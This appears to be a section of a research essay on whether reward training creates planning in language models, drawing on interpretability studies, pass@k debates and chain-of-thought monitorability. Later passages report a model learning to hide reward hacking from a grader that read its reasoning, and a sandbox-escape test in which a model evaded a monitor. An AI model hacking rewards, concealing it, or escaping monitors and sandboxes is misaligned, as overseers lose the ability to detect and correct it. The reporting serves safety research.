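The Sokoban network began with random weights, so its planning must have come from training on rewards. A large language model is pretrained first, and some base models can already prepare for a rhyme or a noun. The best way to find out what a reward adds would be to measure planning in the same model before and after training on that reward. Two studies come fairly close, but both compared released models whose post-training combined several methods.

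### Code problems before and after instruction tuning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into features, much as a transcoder does. By their definition, a model plans for a later token if one of its features meets two criteria:

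- Future-token encoding means that the feature promotes the later token. When the researchers translate the feature directly into scores for possible tokens, the later token must rank near the top.
- Precursor influence means that the feature also shapes the text before the later token. Suppressing it at an earlier position must change the next token and at least one token after that, and must remove the later token from the output.

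If a feature promotes the later token but has an effect only immediately before that token appears, the model is improvising. The researchers left out cases where suppression produced nonsense and cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt, since the model might be attending to it there.

They applied the criteria to MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. They could classify the tuned model's behaviour on 24 of the first 60 problems it solved correctly.

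| How the tuned model solved the problem | Problems | Also solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| By planning | 13 | 7 |
| By improvising | 11 | 11 |

If the base model's six failures had nothing to do with planning, the chance of all six falling in the planning group would be only about 1%. But the planning problems may have been harder. The selection also favoured the tuned model, because the researchers used only problems it had solved.

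One problem that illustrates the change required a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers. The correct formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. As the tuned model wrote the first bracket, features for the later "2" were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a recursive function that failed the tests. The base model also had features for the "2", but it had others for a minus sign that belonged to an incorrect formula, and it wrote the incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one.

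Another problem was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. The tuned model had features for "sort" before it began writing the solution, and it then sorted the digits. The base model had features for "max" instead and never sorted them. Suppressing the tuned model's plan made it give the same wrong answer as the base model.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refined planning that already existed, by helping the model choose the right plan. Their evidence for planning in the base model is mostly a few examples like these. But "2" is a very common token in code, so a feature that promotes it may represent the number in general. Suppressing that feature could spoil the formula even if the model had not planned to write that particular "2".

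The researchers also tested the tuned model on the carrot couplet that Claude had completed. The tuned model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. Jacopin later failed to find planned rhymes in the base version too, so post-training doesn't seem to have given this small model the ability that Claude showed.

Instruction tuning, in the strict sense, is supervised fine-tuning, which still maximises token-level likelihood rather than an outcome reward. But developers often add RLHF before releasing a model as "instruction-tuned", as Google did with Gemma 2. Comparing the released base and instruction-tuned models therefore can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of RLHF.

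### Recurring passages in tuned models

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF by comparing base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions tuned on human preferences. The tuned models were consistently worse at next-token prediction across nine collections of text, including conversations similar to those used in RLHF. They remained worse even after both versions received more next-token training on each collection.

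Only one set of probabilities maximizes likelihood, so a model that moves away from it to earn more reward must predict ordinary text less well. In the accountant example, the best policy for the bookkeeper grader raises the average loss on the original sentences from 0.90 to 1.37 nats. Worse prediction is therefore not evidence of planning. Training on rollouts doesn't always worsen prediction either. Jelassi and colleagues' energy-based method used rollouts and lowered the loss on held-out text.

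The tuned models also gave their most likely token a much higher probability when they continued their own text. The average was nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the tuned models' average was no higher than the base models'.

To look for structure in longer answers, Li and colleagues gave models 80 short prompts and sampled 100 answers to each. They restricted the base model's sampling more tightly, so that its wording varied about as much as the post-trained model's. They then lined up the answers with a program biologists use to align genetic sequences, and searched for what they call anchor spans, which are passages of at least 30 characters that occur at the same place in at least 20 of the 100 answers.

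When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, the tuned model repeated several passages word for word and in the same order in nearly all its answers, with varied text between them. The base model's answers to similar prompts did not share this structure. On average across all the prompts, the most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60% of the tuned model's answers to a prompt.

Li and colleagues interpret the anchor spans as an implicit blueprint for the answer. They argue that a plan is of little use if the planner can't control what happens next. A base model samples tokens from a broad distribution, so its later tokens may ruin a plan. When a model keeps returning to familiar passages, its later text is predictable enough to plan around. This is a plausible explanation for why outcome reward would favour predictable text, at least when predictability helps the model reach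 a high score.

But a model could produce the same pattern without planning. A clerk may begin every letter with "Thank you for your enquiry" and end with "Yours sincerely" out of habit, without thinking of the ending while writing the beginning. A language model could learn similar habits from supervised fine-tuning on answers with a standard layout, or from a reward model that scores such a layout higher. Comparing finished answers shows that the passages recur, but not whether a representation of a later passage influenced the text before it.

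The researchers used linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B to predict up to three tokens beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate for the tuned model on its own text than for the base model on its own text, but the researchers acknowledge that the tuned model's text is easier to predict. The base model's hidden states also predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's states predicted the base model's text. This fits the view that RLHF narrowed the range of texts the model writes, and it gives little reason to think that RLHF added new lookahead.

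### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning on correct answers might also mainly concentrate a model on things it could already do. Researchers have debated this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$
\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.
$$

In 2025, Yang Yue and others compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but with enough attempts the base models solved more. Yue and others concluded that the training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

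An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer produce one of the solutions that the base model occasionally found.

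Researchers at NVIDIA replied the same year with a much longer training run on a wider range of tasks. Their trained model still outperformed the base model at large values of $k$ on some tasks, including some where the base model failed every attempt. Perhaps the earlier training runs had stopped too soon, or had used problems that the base models were already good at.

Pass@k also has a weakness as a measure of ability because it counts lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including it. A base model's high score at large $k$ may therefore include problems it can't really solve.

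The distinction between new and existing abilities is also less clear than the debate suggests. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by $e^{R/\beta}$, then normalizes. With a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, this factor is about 485 million. A correct answer that the base model would write once in a billion attempts would then have a probability of about one third. The base model had the ability in one sense, but nobody could have used it or even found it by sampling. Training might never find it either, because the model would rarely generate the correct answer and so rarely be rewarded for it.

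Smaller experiments have shown that reward can select an existing method, as in Tsilivis and colleagues' parity task, or build a new one from single steps, as in Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain task. Jelassi and colleagues' 2026 results look more like selection. In their programming experiment, the model trained with a verifiable reward beat the supervised model by 5.5 percentage points with one attempt, but by only 2.4 with 16.

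Evidence about the largest models is less direct. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on held-out code. Log-perplexity is the average loss on the next token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then about seven times as fast.

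Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz therefore credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from a small amount of code and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during this period. But the models improved so much that post-training must have done much more than polish their answers.

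Even so, this doesn't show that post-training created the underlying abilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that other methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. His earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), describes the first promising results on reasoning models, from mid-2023, as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". Raschka similarly thinks that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. These are opinions from people who work on such models, but the published loss figures are compatible with either side of the dispute.

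A pass@k score also does not show where the reasoning took place. A model may solve more problems because it computes more before its first token, or because it writes out more useful intermediate steps.

### Planning in written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a reward for the answer also reinforces the reasoning. The reward can therefore make written plans more common without teaching the model to hold a plan in its hidden states.

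Written notes also reduce the need for hidden lookahead, as they would on a path-star graph. For example, a model completing a couplet could first list "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes, then write a line that ends with one of them.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that, after reinforcement learning, predicted in its written reasoning how a computer would respond to a command before running it. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to unknown recipients. The trained model correctly predicted that changing the server's routing settings alone wouldn't help, because the server checked the recipient first, so it changed the list of accepted recipients instead. Before this training, the model predicted the effect incorrectly. Overall, the accuracy of its predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

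Here the model looks ahead to choose an action, and it does so in text that anyone can read. However, this stage of training appears to have rewarded the model for predicting the computer's responses, not for completing tasks. If so, the example shows that a model can use better predictions in a written plan, but not that outcome reward produced those predictions.

The shift to written reasoning makes comparisons before and after post-training harder to interpret, because hidden planning could decrease while the model plans more overall. Nainani and colleagues' method would have trouble detecting this, because it excludes later tokens that already appear in the model's context. If a model had written "rabbit" in its notes, a feature for "rabbit" might reflect only attention to those notes.

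For people who supervise AI systems, written plans are useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. Models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for written reasoning.)

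But the same reward that encourages useful reasoning can also encourage misleading reasoning if the grader sees that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which examined a small training run where the written reasoning could affect the reward. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

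The second run makes this good evidence that the reward on the reasoning caused the change. Leaving out a suspicious remark raised the model's score, so training reinforced the omission. The model need not have predicted the grader's reaction, since the reward could have reinforced reasoning that left out such remarks by chance.

Other training pressures can almost eliminate written reasoning, as the likelihood-based reward did in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' proof experiments. An outcome reward therefore doesn't always favour written plans; the effect depends on whether writing them improves the score and on what the grader has access to.

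Findings also differ on how post-training affects a model's control over its reasoning, such as its ability to leave out a topic when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that this control increased with model size but fell quickly with more post-training. The result came partly from two families of open models. By November, OpenAI researchers had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase this control. Both results can be true, since the later finding is only that such training can increase control. Differences in the data and the reward may explain why control fell in one case and rose in the other.

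### Reasoning that leaves no text

The November findings come from *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which measured both models' control over their written reasoning and what they could do without writing any reasoning. Models could do more without written reasoning as the base model became better at predicting text, and some architectural changes helped further. The paper therefore links unwritten reasoning mainly to pretraining and architecture, and control over written reasoning to reinforcement learning and model-generated data.

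If this pattern holds, avoiding reinforcement learning wouldn't keep a model's reasoning visible, because better next-token prediction would still make the model more capable of reasoning internally. Wang, Low and colleagues expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent, though they describe both of their measures as imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

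A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower base-model perplexity can do more without written reasoning. This correlation doesn't establish the cause, because newer models usually also have better architectures and more post-training. OpenAI's models offer a partial check, because post-training expanded greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while perplexity barely changed. If reward were the main source of unwritten reasoning, that ability should have improved a lot over the same period, and it wouldn't follow perplexity so closely.

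Language models have recently improved very quickly at reasoning without writing out their steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

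According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, whereas the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the model answers much faster.

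This result can't show which kind of training was responsible, because GPT-6 Astra had been through both. draganover cites a press report that the model is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. This lets it do more computation before each token without writing out intermediate steps. If the report is right, this architecture could also account for some of the jump from six minutes to 40, whatever the training objective.

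Solving a problem internally also differs from planning a text. To output the answer to a sum, a model has to compute intermediate results, but it doesn't have to represent any token after the answer. Long calculations that a model does without writing them out show that it has the capacity for substantial hidden planning, but not that it uses this capacity to choose words for their later effects.

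AISI also tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do. A monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

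To succeed in this test, a model had to choose actions for their effects, including their effect on the monitor. But the researchers had told it to escape, and it could plan in writing because the monitor didn't see its reasoning. The result is therefore evidence that models are getting better at goal-directed tasks, but we can learn little from it about whether the planning was hidden.

### What a direct test would require

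Neither the comparison of the two Gemma versions nor the work on anchor spans isolates the effect of outcome reward. The steering experiments on rhymes and articles included both base and post-trained models, but here too the post-training mixed several methods. Pochinkov and colleagues decoded upcoming paragraphs only from a post-trained model, so their results have no baseline from before post-training.

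A more direct test would start with a model saved just before reinforcement learning. The researchers would train one copy on an outcome reward and another by next-token prediction on equally many correct answers. The second copy should learn from new rollouts throughout training, because otherwise the comparison could not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of exploration. With written reasoning turned off, they could then suppress features for later words in the original model and both trained copies, and measure how much the preceding text changed.

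They would also need problems that all three versions can solve. Otherwise a version might appear to plan less only because it gets more answers wrong. If reward mainly selects existing plans, the trained model should use features already in the saved copy but activate them more reliably. Hanna and Ameisen produced a similar change in mid-sized Qwen models by boosting features that were too weak to make the models write "an". If reward creates new planning, boosting the saved copy's features should not be enough to reproduce it.
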